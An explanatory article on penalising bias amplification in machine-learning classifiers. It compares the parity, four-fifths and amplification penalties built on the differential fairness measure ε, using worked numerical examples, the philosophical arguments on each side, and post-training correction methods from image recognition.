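# Penalising bias amplification: training a classifier not to worsen the disparities in its data

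## How a classifier can be more unequal than its training data

Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay". Developers build most of them by machine learning, which fits the sorting rule to records of past cases. If one group did worse than another in those records, the classifier will usually show a gap between the groups too. This gap can be smaller or larger than the one in the records, and researchers call an increase bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) named the effect in image recognition. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) used the inequality already in the data as a threshold in a training penalty, so that training discourages only the inequality the classifier adds.

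### Labels, losses and penalties

Each example in the training data describes one person. It contains features, the facts available at the time of the decision (such as income, work history or a test score), and a label, the recorded outcome that the developer wants to predict. A positive label marks the favourable outcome, such as a repaid loan. A label may not measure exactly what the decision-maker cares about. COMPAS, whose scores US judges see when deciding on bail and sentences, predicts whether a person will reoffend, but its label is a new arrest within two years. This definition conflates arrests with crimes, according to *Differential Fairness* (2023), the extended journal version of the work by Foulds and colleagues.

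Most classifiers produce a probability, then turn it into a decision using a cut-off, commonly 50%. With that cut-off, an applicant given a 70% chance of a positive label gets a yes.

The training loss measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the labels. A common choice is cross-entropy, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to each person's actual label and averages the results. A 90% prediction that comes true has a loss of 0.105, while one that proves wrong has a loss of 2.303, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. An optimiser changes the classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in hundreds or thousands of small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

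Cross-entropy has no term for groups. A developer can add a penalty, an extra term that increases the loss when the classifier has an unwanted property. Training then balances avoiding that property against fitting the data.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. These are protected groups, whose members share a characteristic such as sex or race. Each applicant has a single feature, which is either "high" or "low". In both groups, applicants with the high feature have an 80% chance of a positive label, and those with the low feature have a 20% chance. The only difference between the groups is that 75 applicants in group A have the high feature, compared with 25 in group B.

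| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High feature, positive label | 60 | 20 |
| High feature, negative label | 15 | 5 |
| Low feature, positive label | 5 | 15 |
| Low feature, negative label | 20 | 60 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members that have the positive label. Here the base rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B.

The most accurate classifier accepts every applicant with the high feature and rejects everyone else. It is correct for 80% of applicants in each group. Knowing applicants' groups would not improve its accuracy, because the feature has the same relationship to the label in both groups. The classifier's selection rates, the shares of each group it accepts, are 75% and 25%. The gap between the groups is therefore 50 percentage points in the decisions, compared with 30 in the labels.

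The classifier's mistakes account for the extra 20 points. In group A it wrongly accepts 15 people and wrongly rejects 5, so it accepts ten more people than have positive labels. In group B it wrongly accepts 5 and wrongly rejects 15, so it accepts ten fewer. Each group has 20 errors, but most of group A's are in its favour and most of group B's are against it, because a yes/no decision treats an 80% chance of a positive label as a yes and a 20% chance as a no.

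### Fairness criteria

Whether this classifier is unfair depends on the criterion. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and 75% against 25% plainly fails it.

Equalised odds requires the true-positive rate (the share of people with positive labels whom the classifier accepts) and the false-positive rate (the share of people with negative labels whom it accepts) to be the same in every group. The classifier in the example fails this test too, with true-positive rates of 92% for group A and 57% for group B, and false-positive rates of 43% and 8%. Equalised odds does not require equal selection rates, since a classifier that reproduced every label exactly would satisfy it while selecting 65% of group A and 35% of group B.

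Calibration concerns the probabilities behind the decisions. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the people to whom it gives an 80% chance of a positive label have one, and likewise for every other value. The fairness version requires this within each group. A classifier that gives 80% to people with the high feature and 20% to people with the low one is exactly calibrated for both group A and group B, but it fails the other two criteria. Such conflicts are common, and Foulds and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that equalised odds is typically incompatible with calibrated probabilities.

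The 80% rule, from American employment regulation, treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The classifier selects group B at a third of group A's rate, far below that threshold. The labels also fail the rule, since group B's 35% is only 54% of group A's 65%, so a classifier that copied the data's disparity exactly would still break it.

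The rule has recently lost much of its official backing. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which the Justice Department called unlawful and unconstitutional in an opinion of 9 June 2026. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that none had yet appeared. Four fifths remains a convenient benchmark in fairness research, and one of the training targets below uses it.

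### ε, a single number for disparity

A penalty needs one number that grows as groups grow more unequal. Foulds and colleagues propose a measure that they call differential fairness, after differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data that limits ratios of probabilities in a similar way. For each outcome, yes as well as no, take the probability of that outcome in one group and divide it by the probability in another. Take the logarithm and ignore its sign. The largest value, over all outcomes and all pairs of groups, is ε:

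ε = max over outcomes y and groups i, j of | ln( P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ) |

If every group has the same chance of every outcome, all the ratios are 1, all the logarithms are 0, and ε is 0.

The measure applies to labels as well as to decisions. In the example, group A has positive labels 65/35 times as often as group B, and group B has negative labels 65/35 times as often as group A. The ε of the data, written ε_data, is therefore ln(65/35) = 0.619. For the classifier's decisions both ratios are 75/25, so its ε is ln 3 = 1.099. Bias amplification is the classifier's ε minus ε_data:

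1.099 − 0.619 = 0.480

Undoing the logarithm makes these figures easier to read. An ε of 1.099 means that the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of receiving the same outcome is 3. An amplification of 0.480 means that this ratio is e^0.480, or about 1.62, times as large in the decisions as in the labels. Amplification can also be negative. A classifier that accepted everyone would have an ε of 0 and an amplification of −0.619.

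Because ε covers every outcome, it can be larger than the acceptance rates alone would suggest. Foulds and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires anyone scoring at least 10.5 on a test. Scores average 10 in one group and 12 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The employer hires about 31% of the lower-scoring group and 93% of the higher-scoring one, a ratio of roughly three, whose logarithm is 1.107. But it rejects 69% of the first group and under 7% of the second, a ratio of about ten, and ε is the logarithm of this larger ratio, 2.337.

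A limit on ε is stricter than the 80% rule because ε also covers the unfavourable outcome. The rule covers only the favourable outcome, where a ratio of four fifths corresponds to an ε of −ln 0.8 = 0.2231. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of one group and 80% of another. It passes the rule, since 80 is 89% of 90. But it rejects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, so its ε is ln 2, or 0.693.

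Foulds and colleagues designed the measure for intersectional groups, meaning groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as Black women. They prove that ε computed over the intersections is at least as large as ε computed over any one of the characteristics. In their example of university admissions, ε is 0.233 between genders and 0.867 between races, but 1.511 between the four combinations of gender and race. A developer who limits ε for the combinations therefore also limits it for gender and for race separately.

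### The penalty and its targets

The training objective puts ε next to the ordinary loss. The optimiser looks for the parameters that minimise

loss + λ · max(0, ε − ε1)

where ε is that of the classifier in its current state. The target threshold, ε1, is the level of ε below which the penalty vanishes. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much each unit of ε above the threshold costs. Foulds and colleagues settled on a λ of 0.1 after comparing candidate values on held-out data, so that one unit of excess ε adds 0.1 to the loss. For scale, the calibrated classifier in the worked example has a cross-entropy of 0.500.

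The threshold ε1 is usually set to one of three values. Setting it to 0 gives the parity penalty, which penalises every disparity, whether or not the data already contain it. Setting it to 0.2231 applies the four-fifths ratio to every outcome, rejections as well as acceptances, so the penalty starts once any outcome is more than 1.25 times as likely in one group as in another. Setting it to ε_data gives the amplification penalty, which penalises only disparity beyond that of the data. Above the threshold, an extra 0.1 of ε adds the same amount to the penalty under all three settings. The amplification penalty therefore pushes ε down as strongly as the parity penalty does until ε falls to ε_data, where it becomes zero.

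The classifier's penalty in the example also depends on how one counts its selections. Hard counts use the final decisions, which are 75 acceptances in group A and 25 in group B. Soft counts add up the predicted probabilities. In group A, 75 people at 80% and 25 people at 20% make 65 expected acceptances, and the same calculation for group B gives 35. These totals match the base rates exactly, so soft counts do not capture the disparity that the cut-off introduced.

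| Target threshold ε1 | Penalty on hard counts (ε = 1.099) | Penalty on soft counts (ε = 0.619) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity penalty) | 1.099 | 0.619 |
| 0.2231 (80% rule) | 0.875 | 0.396 |
| ε_data = 0.619 (amplification penalty) | 0.480 | 0 |

These are the penalties before λ multiplies them.

Training uses soft counts, which are based on predicted probabilities, because the optimiser adjusts parameters according to how the objective changes when a parameter moves slightly. Predicted probabilities change smoothly, but a slight move usually leaves every yes/no decision unchanged, so hard counts don't indicate which way to adjust the parameter. Hard counts can also give unstable values of ε when nearly everyone receives the same decision.

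Small groups cause problems under either method. If nobody in a group of ten has a positive outcome, the ratio that defines ε involves a zero and its logarithm is infinite. Foulds and colleagues deal with this by smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. With a constant of 1 for each of the two outcomes, the group's rate becomes 1 in 12 instead of 0 in 10. A related problem arises with large datasets, because developers train on them in small batches and a batch may include no one from the rarest intersectional group. *Differential Fairness* handles this by keeping running totals for each group and updating them with every batch.

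The last row of the table shows a drawback of soft counting. If a developer trained the example's classifier with the amplification penalty, measured in the usual way, the penalty would be zero once the probabilities became accurate. But after the 50% cut-off was applied, the classifier would still accept applicants from group A three times as often as applicants from group B.

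## The case for penalising every disparity

The parity penalty pushes a classifier towards equal selection rates even when the labels show that one group did better than another. The case for it starts from a view about where such differences come from. Foulds and colleagues draw their view from intersectionality, the study, in law and feminist scholarship, of how racism, sexism and other kinds of disadvantage combine. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in the 1980s. The approach grew out of the observation that racism and sexism together harm Black women more than the sum of their separate effects.

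### Where differences in merit come from

Foulds and colleagues argue against a principle they call infra-marginality. Under this principle, one should call a decision biased only after allowing for group differences in "merit" or "risk", such as the chance of repaying a loan or of carrying contraband at a police stop. They object that this treats society as a level playing field. Poverty, discrimination and mass incarceration affect how people perform and what their records show, so a gap in measured merit may itself result from unfair treatment.

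Foulds and colleagues' main example is a university that trains a classifier on past students' grades and uses it to choose new students. Students from marginalised groups more often face chronic stress, poor access to healthcare and bullying, all of which can lower their grades. A classifier that predicts grades accurately will carry these effects into admissions. The researchers therefore treat predicting grades as a statistical problem and deciding whom to admit as a question of policy, and they see no reason why accurate prediction should be the main goal of admissions.

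Sometimes the label is only another person's judgement. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, describe a program that St George's, a medical school, built around 1980 to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until the correlation between its scores and the selection panel's exceeded 90%. In copying the panel, it also reduced women's and racial minorities' chances of an interview.

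Unfair causes alone do not imply that selection rates should be equal. That conclusion also requires assuming that groups do not differ much in potential, meaning what their members could have achieved without unfair disadvantages. The fairness literature calls this assumption "We're All Equal", and Foulds and colleagues state it openly. The evidence they cite makes it plausible that unfair treatment explains part of many gaps, but does not show how much of the gap in a particular dataset is due to unfair treatment.

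### Five criteria

From this argument Foulds and colleagues derive five criteria for a fairness measure:

- A: It should consider several protected characteristics at once.
- B: It should protect every intersection of them, such as Black women.
- C: It should still protect each characteristic separately, such as women as a whole.
- D: It should protect minority groups, who often suffer most from discrimination.
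- E: It should ensure that systematic differences between groups, which they assume to come from structural oppression, are "rectified, rather than codified".

Criterion E is the reason for penalising every disparity. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that measuring only amplification relaxes it.

Criterion D rules out some measures that look similar to ε. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed one called subgroup fairness, which multiplies the gap between a group's selection rate and that of the whole population by the group's share of the population. Foulds and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority makes up half the population, the minority's score is 0.175. If it makes up 1%, its score is about 0.007, although its members are no better off. In both cases ε is ln 8, or 2.079. The weighting does make the score easier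 to estimate reliably from a sample. Without it, a developer needs a reasonable amount of data on every group, including the smallest.

### What a small ε guarantees

Foulds and colleagues chose ε partly because it limits how unequally a classifier can distribute benefits. Suppose each outcome has some non-negative value to the person who receives it. A group's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. No outcome is more than e^ε times as likely in one group as in another, so each term in one group's sum is at most e^ε times the matching term in the other's. One group's expected utility is therefore at most e^ε times the other's.

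If a loan is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and ε is ln 3, white men could receive up to three times the expected utility of white women. The limit holds whatever values people attach to the outcomes. A classifier that met a target ε of 0 would give every group the same expected utility. At a target of 0.2231, one group could have up to 1.25 times as much as another, and at 0.619, the ε_data of the worked example, up to 1.86 times as much. The penalty pushes a classifier towards its target but doesn't guarantee that it gets there, so a developer has to measure ε after training to know which limit applies.

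The guarantee covers only the direct effect of the classifier's own decisions. *Differential Fairness* points out that the guarantee no longer holds if a judge sees a risk score, combines it with other knowledge of the defendant and decides differently.

A small ε also limits what an outcome reveals about a person's group. Learning that someone got a loan can change the odds that they belong to one group rather than another by a factor of at most e^ε. In the worked example, the two groups are the same size, so the odds that an applicant comes from group A are 1 to 1 before the decision and 3 to 1 once an observer knows the classifier accepted them. If ε were 0, the odds would stay at 1 to 1, and a lender could not use the decision to guess an applicant's race or sex and discriminate later.

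A theorem shows that a limit on ε for combinations of characteristics also holds for each characteristic alone and for partial combinations, such as gender and race without nationality. A classifier that meets criterion B under ε therefore also meets criterion C.

The proof relies on the fact that an average lies between its lowest and highest components. The selection rate for women is the average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, weighted by group size. Combining groups therefore cannot raise the highest rate or lower the lowest, so the largest ratio between groups cannot grow. The same holds for every other outcome.

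In the university example from the previous section, rejection rates for the four combinations of gender and race range from 6.9% to 31.3%. The overall rates for the two genders, 22.0% and 17.4%, both fall within that range. The theorem holds even though the gender with the lower rejection rate within each race has the higher rate overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

Equal acceptance rates for each characteristic alone do not guarantee equal rates for their combinations. Kearns and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering, and describe a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so ε is 0 for either characteristic alone. Across the four combinations, ε is infinite because the classifier accepts everyone in two groups and no one in the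 other two.

The theorem also saves work, because limiting ε for the full combinations of characteristics limits it for all the broader groups. Five characteristics with two values each give 32 full combinations, but 242 groups when the broader ones are included.

### The 80% rule as a middle target

An ε of exactly 0 is hard to reach, because even a process that treats everyone alike will produce slightly different rates in a finite sample. The 80% rule sets a threshold that tolerates small gaps but doesn't depend on how unequal the data are. Foulds and colleagues based ε on this rule but replaced its single cut-off with a continuous scale. Setting ε1 to 0.2231 restores the cut-off.

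The 80% target lies between the other two only if ε_data is above 0.2231. It does in the worked example, where ε_data is 0.619. If the base rates were 50% and 45%, ε_data would be only 0.105, and the 80% target would permit more disparity than the amplification penalty.

### Penalties on error rates

Developers had already used training penalties for other kinds of fairness. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, penalised gaps between two groups in their false-positive rates and in their false-negative rates (the share of people with positive labels whom the classifier rejects). Error rates, like hard counts, do not change smoothly with the parameters, so Bechavod and Ligett used a substitute. For false positives, they averaged the classifier's raw scores over the people with negative labels in each group and penalised the difference between the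 two averages. For false negatives, they did the same with people with positive labels.

One of their examples shows why it can help to build fairness into training. Half the people have positive labels. Group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and a separate feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier ignores the feature, accepting everyone in one group and no one in the other. Adjusting this classifier's decisions after training can equalise the error rates only by making the decisions random, which lowers accuracy to 50%. With a strong enough penalty during training, the classifier uses the feature instead. It is then right 80% of the time and has the same error rates in both groups.

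That classifier would still receive a parity penalty. It accepts 74% of one group and 26% of the other, because 90% of the first group and 10% of the second have positive labels. Its ε is 1.046. Bechavod and Ligett's penalty assumes the labels are correct and depends only on differences in error rates between groups, whereas the parity penalty compares selection rates without using the labels. Foulds and Pan recommend error-rate criteria when the harm comes from wrong predictions, and parity when there is reason to doubt the labels.

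Developers can now get such penalties from standard software. The library fairret supplies them as terms to add to the loss of a model built in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of fairret and four other toolkits. For 12 of the 20 methods in these toolkits, it found no clear statement of which kinds of protected characteristics the method can handle, which a developer concerned with intersectional groups would need to know first.

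*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) presents a parity penalty that covers several protected characteristics at once. It also extends the idea to predicted quantities, such as prices. Two groups can have the same average prediction but very different spreads, so the paper's criterion requires the whole distribution of predictions to be independent of the protected characteristics.

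### Accuracy and levelling down

If base rates differ between groups, a classifier that selects both groups at the same rate must disagree with some labels. In the worked example, the most accurate classifier selects 75% of one group and 25% of the other. Equalising these rates requires changing at least 50 of its 200 decisions, which means treating some applicants with the same feature differently according to their group. Each change replaces a decision that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 20% chance, so the classifier makes 30 fewer correct decisions and its accuracy falls from 80% to 65%.

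Foulds and Pan reply that this loss is intentional. Parity makes sense when one believes that the labels are unfair, because a classifier that matched unfair labels perfectly would be unfair too. They still limit the loss, usually by choosing the penalty settings that give the smallest disparity while keeping accuracy on held-out data above a floor, for instance 95% of the classifier's accuracy without a penalty. A 95% floor would rule out full parity in the worked example, where parity reduces accuracy to about 81% of its original level.

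A harder problem is that equal rates need not help anyone. In the worked example, accuracy is 65% whether the classifier accepts 75, 50 or 25 applicants from each group. If it accepts 25, group B gains nothing and 50 members of group A lose their places. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and objects that it does avoidable harm to the better-off group without directly benefiting the other.

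ε cannot tell these cases apart, because it is 0 in all three. The utility guarantee has the same weakness, since it limits the ratio between groups and says nothing about how much either receives. A classifier that rejected everyone would satisfy it perfectly.

Foulds and Pan discuss a satirical version of this problem, in which an algorithm chooses which elderly people to turn into food. At first it picks mostly white men, so a fairness correction raises the risk for women and transgender people. They answer that developers should not deploy such a model. They expect data scientists and the people affected to inspect a classifier's behaviour as well as its fairness score, and to add further penalties where they find problems. They also report that penalising ε narrowed the gaps for almost every subgroup in their tests, but levelling down can also narrow a gap. The risk of levelling down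 is smaller where the number of places is fixed in advance, as in many admissions decisions, because a place that one group loses goes to another.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, made a related objection in *approaching fairness* (2016), calling demographic parity "seriously flawed". Demographic parity allows a classifier to choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, provided the percentages match. A luxury hotel chain could satisfy it by showing a promotion at equal rates to wealthy white people and to poorer Black people who are unlikely to visit. Hardt adds that this kind of selection can happen without ill intent when there is less training data about one group.

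Foulds and Pan respond that no single measure can detect every kind of bad behaviour. The training objective also offers some protection because it still includes the ordinary loss, which rises when the classifier ranks people badly within a group. That protection is weakest for small groups, which contribute little to the average loss.

### Disparities with a legitimate cause

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted men to its graduate programmes at a higher rate than women, although more than half of the departments admitted women at the higher rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. The choice of department is a confounder, a third factor that affects the outcome and differs between groups, so equalising the overall rates could give one group an undeserved advantage.

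For such cases, Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness with confounders. It computes ε separately within each department and reports the largest value, so a university scores well if every department treats the groups alike.

They also state a theorem that a limit on ε within every department applies to the university as a whole. A small example shows that this is wrong. Suppose one department admits 80% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of gender, and 75% of men but only 25% of women apply to the first. Within each department ε is 0, but the university admits 65% of men and 35% of women, so overall ε is 0.619. The proof, which *Differential Fairness* prints in full, fails because it divides the terms for different departments by different numbers, which changes the ratio it is supposed to limit. Measuring ε within departments therefore gives up the guarantee about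 overall utility.

Whether it is acceptable to treat the choice of department as legitimate depends on why people apply where they do. *Differential Fairness* itself notes that gender discrimination varies between fields and strongly influences which subjects women choose. If discrimination keeps women out of the less selective departments, treating their choice as legitimate hides part of the unfairness.

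Often nobody knows whether a disparity has a legitimate cause, and Foulds and Pan argue that a developer should then lean towards parity. Removing a fair disparity harms the advantaged group, but keeping an unfair one harms the disadvantaged group, which usually has fewer resources to absorb the harm. If the two mistakes are equally large and the disparity is at least as likely to be unfair as fair, correcting it does less expected harm. Their conditions are good reason to suspect unfairness, no evidence of a legitimate cause and little loss of accuracy. The argument also depends on the favourable outcome benefiting whoever receives it, which may not be true for a borrower who cannot repay the loan.

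### Whether parity goes far enough

The philosopher Youjin Kong criticises parity from the opposite direction in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). Kong argues that computer scientists have reduced intersectionality to dividing people into smaller groups, when it is really about how racism, sexism and other systems of oppression work together. Dividing people by 30 characteristics with two values each also produces more than a billion groups, most of them empty or nearly so. But stopping the division earlier means choosing which groups deserve protection, and Kong thinks any such choice is open to the charge of gerrymandering.

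Foulds and colleagues address the dilemma practically by limiting the intended use of ε to between 4 and 32 groups, based on characteristics such as those in American civil rights law. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the law then determines whom the measure protects.

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, generated sets of 10,000 artificial loan applicants in which gender and race affected approval separately, only in combination, or in both ways. The measures they tested, including a smoothed version of ε, rose with either kind of discrimination and could not distinguish between them. This is a problem for diagnosing the cause of a disparity but less of one for a penalty, because equalising the rates of all the combined groups removes the gap whichever way it arose.

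Kong's final objection is to parity as a goal. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which Black women are very rare. If the programme achieves parity by admitting one third of each group, it takes ten of the men and one of the women, which reproduces the existing imbalance. Kong suggests that a fair system might admit two of the women, or all three.

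The parity penalty would discourage this. If the programme admitted two of the three women and a third of the men, ε would be ln 2, or 0.693, the same as if the rates were reversed. Because ε ignores the direction of a gap, no choice of target threshold can make training favour a disadvantaged group. In *Differential Fairness*, Foulds and colleagues broadly agree with Kong that parity may not go far enough. They defend parity as a starting point that suits many applications, and leave for future work an extension that would correct unfairness beyond it.

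## The case for penalising only the disparity a classifier adds

The amplification penalty sets its threshold at ε_data, so a classifier can reproduce the disparity in its training data without penalty. Foulds and colleagues propose both this target and parity. They call parity "relatively progressive" because it treats disparities as largely the result of oppression, and the amplification measure "more politically conservative" because it does not try to correct unfairness in the original data.

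### Responsibility for what the classifier adds

A lender's records can show a disparity before anyone trains a classifier on them. Schooling, wages and past lending, which the developer does not control, may all have contributed to it. But the developer does control how the classifier turns the records into decisions, so it is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for any disparity that first appears at that stage.

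*Differential Fairness* interprets the difference between two values of ε as the extra "fairness cost" of using one procedure instead of another. When the labels record past decisions, such as whom a firm's managers hired, subtracting the data's ε from the classifier's compares the classifier with the managers it would replace. If the labels instead record outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans, the baseline is the borrowers' repayment, so the difference does not show whether the classifier is fairer than the loan officers were.

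Foulds and colleagues also extend their utility guarantee to amplification, stating that a classifier can multiply the inequality in expected utility by at most e raised to the power of the amplification (1.62 in the worked example), whatever values people attach to the outcomes. The guarantee holds for the worst case over all possible values, but not for every set of values. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of another have positive labels, and the classifier accepts 50% and 25%. The largest ratio in the labels is between the negative rates, 20% to 10%, and the largest ratio in the decisions is between the acceptance rates, 50% to 25%. ε is ln 2 both times, so the amplification is 0. But if only acceptance has any value, the better-off group's advantage has grown from a factor of 1.125 to 2.

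### Differences that may be legitimate

Infra-marginality, the principle that Foulds and colleagues argue against, began as a statistical point about tests for discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and others a 75% chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. Under a common test for bias, the lower success rate would count as a sign that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they applied the same threshold to everyone.

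Comparing search rates does not solve the problem. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could arise whether officers use a lower threshold for the first group or for the second. Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds directly, together with each group's distribution of risk. They applied their method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the older test can mislead in practice.

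A gap in selection rates therefore does not prove that a decision-maker held groups to different standards. This is a reason to hesitate before penalising every gap, but a weaker reason to use the data's disparity as the baseline. Simoiu and colleagues define the absence of discrimination as one threshold for all groups, and the 50% cut-off in the worked example meets that standard but still amplifies the disparity. *Differential Fairness* acknowledges that infra-marginality is a technical point, but also uses the word for a broader, merit-based outlook opposed to parity.

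Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in measured risk may themselves result from discrimination. They suggest that members of a minority who expect discrimination may act nervously when police stop them, making innocent people harder to tell from guilty ones.

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) gives a philosophical argument that more directly supports taking the baseline from the data. The argument starts from the idea that only a relevant and proportionate difference justifies different treatment. Eva measures that difference between groups by their base rates. The resulting criterion, base rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates.

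Eva compares this with a rule from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. That rule needs a measure of how similar two people are, and if a machine-learning program supplies the measure, someone must check whether that program is fair. Base rates don't raise this problem because an analyst can count them.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a different objection to base rate tracking. Each person belongs to many groups, such as women, people under 30 and residents of a particular town, and these groups have different base rates. The paper argues that base rate tracking either assumes without justification that one of these groupings is the relevant one, or concerns only fairness to groups, which carries much less moral weight than fairness to individuals.

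### A smaller conflict with accuracy

The amplification target also conflicts less with accurate prediction. If a classifier is calibrated within a group, its average predicted probability for that group equals the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates must then have different averages, so *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) finds parity of average scores inconsistent with calibration. A developer therefore has to distort accurate probabilities to reduce the parity penalty on soft counts, whereas calibrated probabilities already make the amplification penalty 0.

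The amplification target lowers the accuracy of final decisions, but by less than parity does. In the worked example, changing 20 decisions to bring the selection rates back to the base rates lowers accuracy from 80% to 74%, whereas full parity lowers it to 65%. Foulds and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy from the amplification penalty in their own experiments.

### Agreement without a shared explanation

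People often disagree about why groups differ in a dataset, and the evidence may not settle the question. One person may think that a gap in loan repayment reflects real differences in income, and another that it reflects discrimination. They will disagree about parity, but they can both object to a classifier that widens the gap. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, similarly describes amplification as a notion of bias that does not depend on a prior view about parity. However, someone who thinks that one threshold for everyone is the only fair rule would accept the extra disparity in the worked example.

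Measuring amplification also requires less information, because it uses only the labels, the groups and the decisions. If Berkeley's admissions records had omitted the department, nobody could have calculated ε within each department. Foulds and colleagues suggest trying to infer such a hidden factor statistically, or measuring amplification instead.

They also suggest reporting both ε and the amplification when the effect of oppression is unknown, and informally describe the two numbers as "upper and lower bounds" on the system's unfairness. If oppression caused all of the disparity in the data, the classifier's whole ε is unfair, and if it caused none, only the amplification is. In the worked example, the unfairness would lie between 0.480 and 1.099.

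This range holds only if the fair level of disparity is between 0 and ε_data. The true figure could be below the range if the labels understate a legitimate difference, or above it if the disadvantaged group would have done better than the other without oppression.

### Matching the gender ratios in the data

The first methods for reducing amplification adjusted a model's predictions after training. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied two image-recognition tasks. In one, a model names the activity in a photograph and the people and things involved, including the person performing the activity (the agent). In the other, it lists the objects in the photograph. In these tasks the model predicts gender from the image, whereas a lender usually has an applicant's characteristics on record.

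Zhao and colleagues measure an activity's bias towards men as the number of its images with a male agent divided by the number with either a male or a female agent. They calculate this score once from the training labels and again from the model's predictions on new images. Men are the agents in 33% of cooking images in the training data, but in only 16% in the predictions.

They pair each activity or object with the gender it appears with more often in the training data, and average the increase in bias score across these pairs. On their development images, this mean amplification was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. With the average increase, an activity whose agents were 70% men in the training data would have 75% men in the predictions. Later work has found flaws in this measure. According to *DPA* (2024), for example, it assumes that a dataset with balanced numbers has no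 bias to amplify.

Their correction requires the share of men for each activity to stay within 0.05 of its training value. For cooking, the predicted share would have to lie between 28% and 38%. A single photograph has no gender ratio, so the algorithm works on the whole collection of new images at once. It uses Lagrange multipliers, which act like prices on breaking a limit:

1. The model labels every image in the usual way.
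2. The algorithm calculates the predicted share of men for each activity and compares it with the upper and lower limits.
3. Each limit has a multiplier, which starts at 0. The multiplier rises when the share breaks the limit, by an amount proportional to the excess. It falls again, though never below 0, when the share is back within the limit.
4. The multipliers change the scores that the model gives to each label. For cooking, they raise the score for a male agent and lower it for a female one. The model then labels every image again.

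The process repeats until every activity is within its limits or 100 rounds have passed. The first images to switch are those for which the model's two scores were close. The algorithm never uses the correct labels of the new images, but relies on their gender ratios being similar to those in the training data.

The results on a separate set of test images were as follows.

| | Activities, before → after | Objects, before → after |
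|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 → 0.025 | 0.040 → 0.021 |
| Activities or objects outside the limits | 149 → 102 | 38 → 16 |
| Recognition performance | 24.14% → 24.01% | 45.40% → 45.38% |

Mean amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of performance. But 102 of the 212 activities were still outside their limits. In the cooking example, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 28% limit.

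### Correcting the whole distribution

Zhao and colleagues looked only at the model's final choice for each image, and choosing one answer can exaggerate a small difference, as the cut-off does in the worked example. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) found that the predicted probabilities also amplified bias on the activity task, by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.097 for the final choices.

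Their correction replaces the model's probability distribution with the nearest one in which the expected share of men for every activity is close to its training value. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

The algorithm multiplies the probability of each possible labelling by a factor that depends only on its activity and the agent's gender, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The same set of factors applies to the whole collection, so once the algorithm has found them, it can correct each image separately.

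This almost eliminated amplification in the probabilities, reducing it from 0.032 to −0.005. The number of activities more than 0.05 away from their training ratio fell from 109 to 5, and accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. But amplification in the final choices fell by only 31%, from 0.097 to 0.067. Jia and colleagues attribute much of the remaining amplification to having to choose a single answer. Soft counts have the same drawback in the worked example.

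### One-sided and two-sided targets

Both image methods use two-sided targets. A model whose predicted cooks were half men and half women would exceed the 38% limit. The constraint stops the model from exaggerating the imbalance in the data, but also from moving to parity. The amplification penalty is one-sided, so a classifier that selects both groups at equal rates incurs no penalty.

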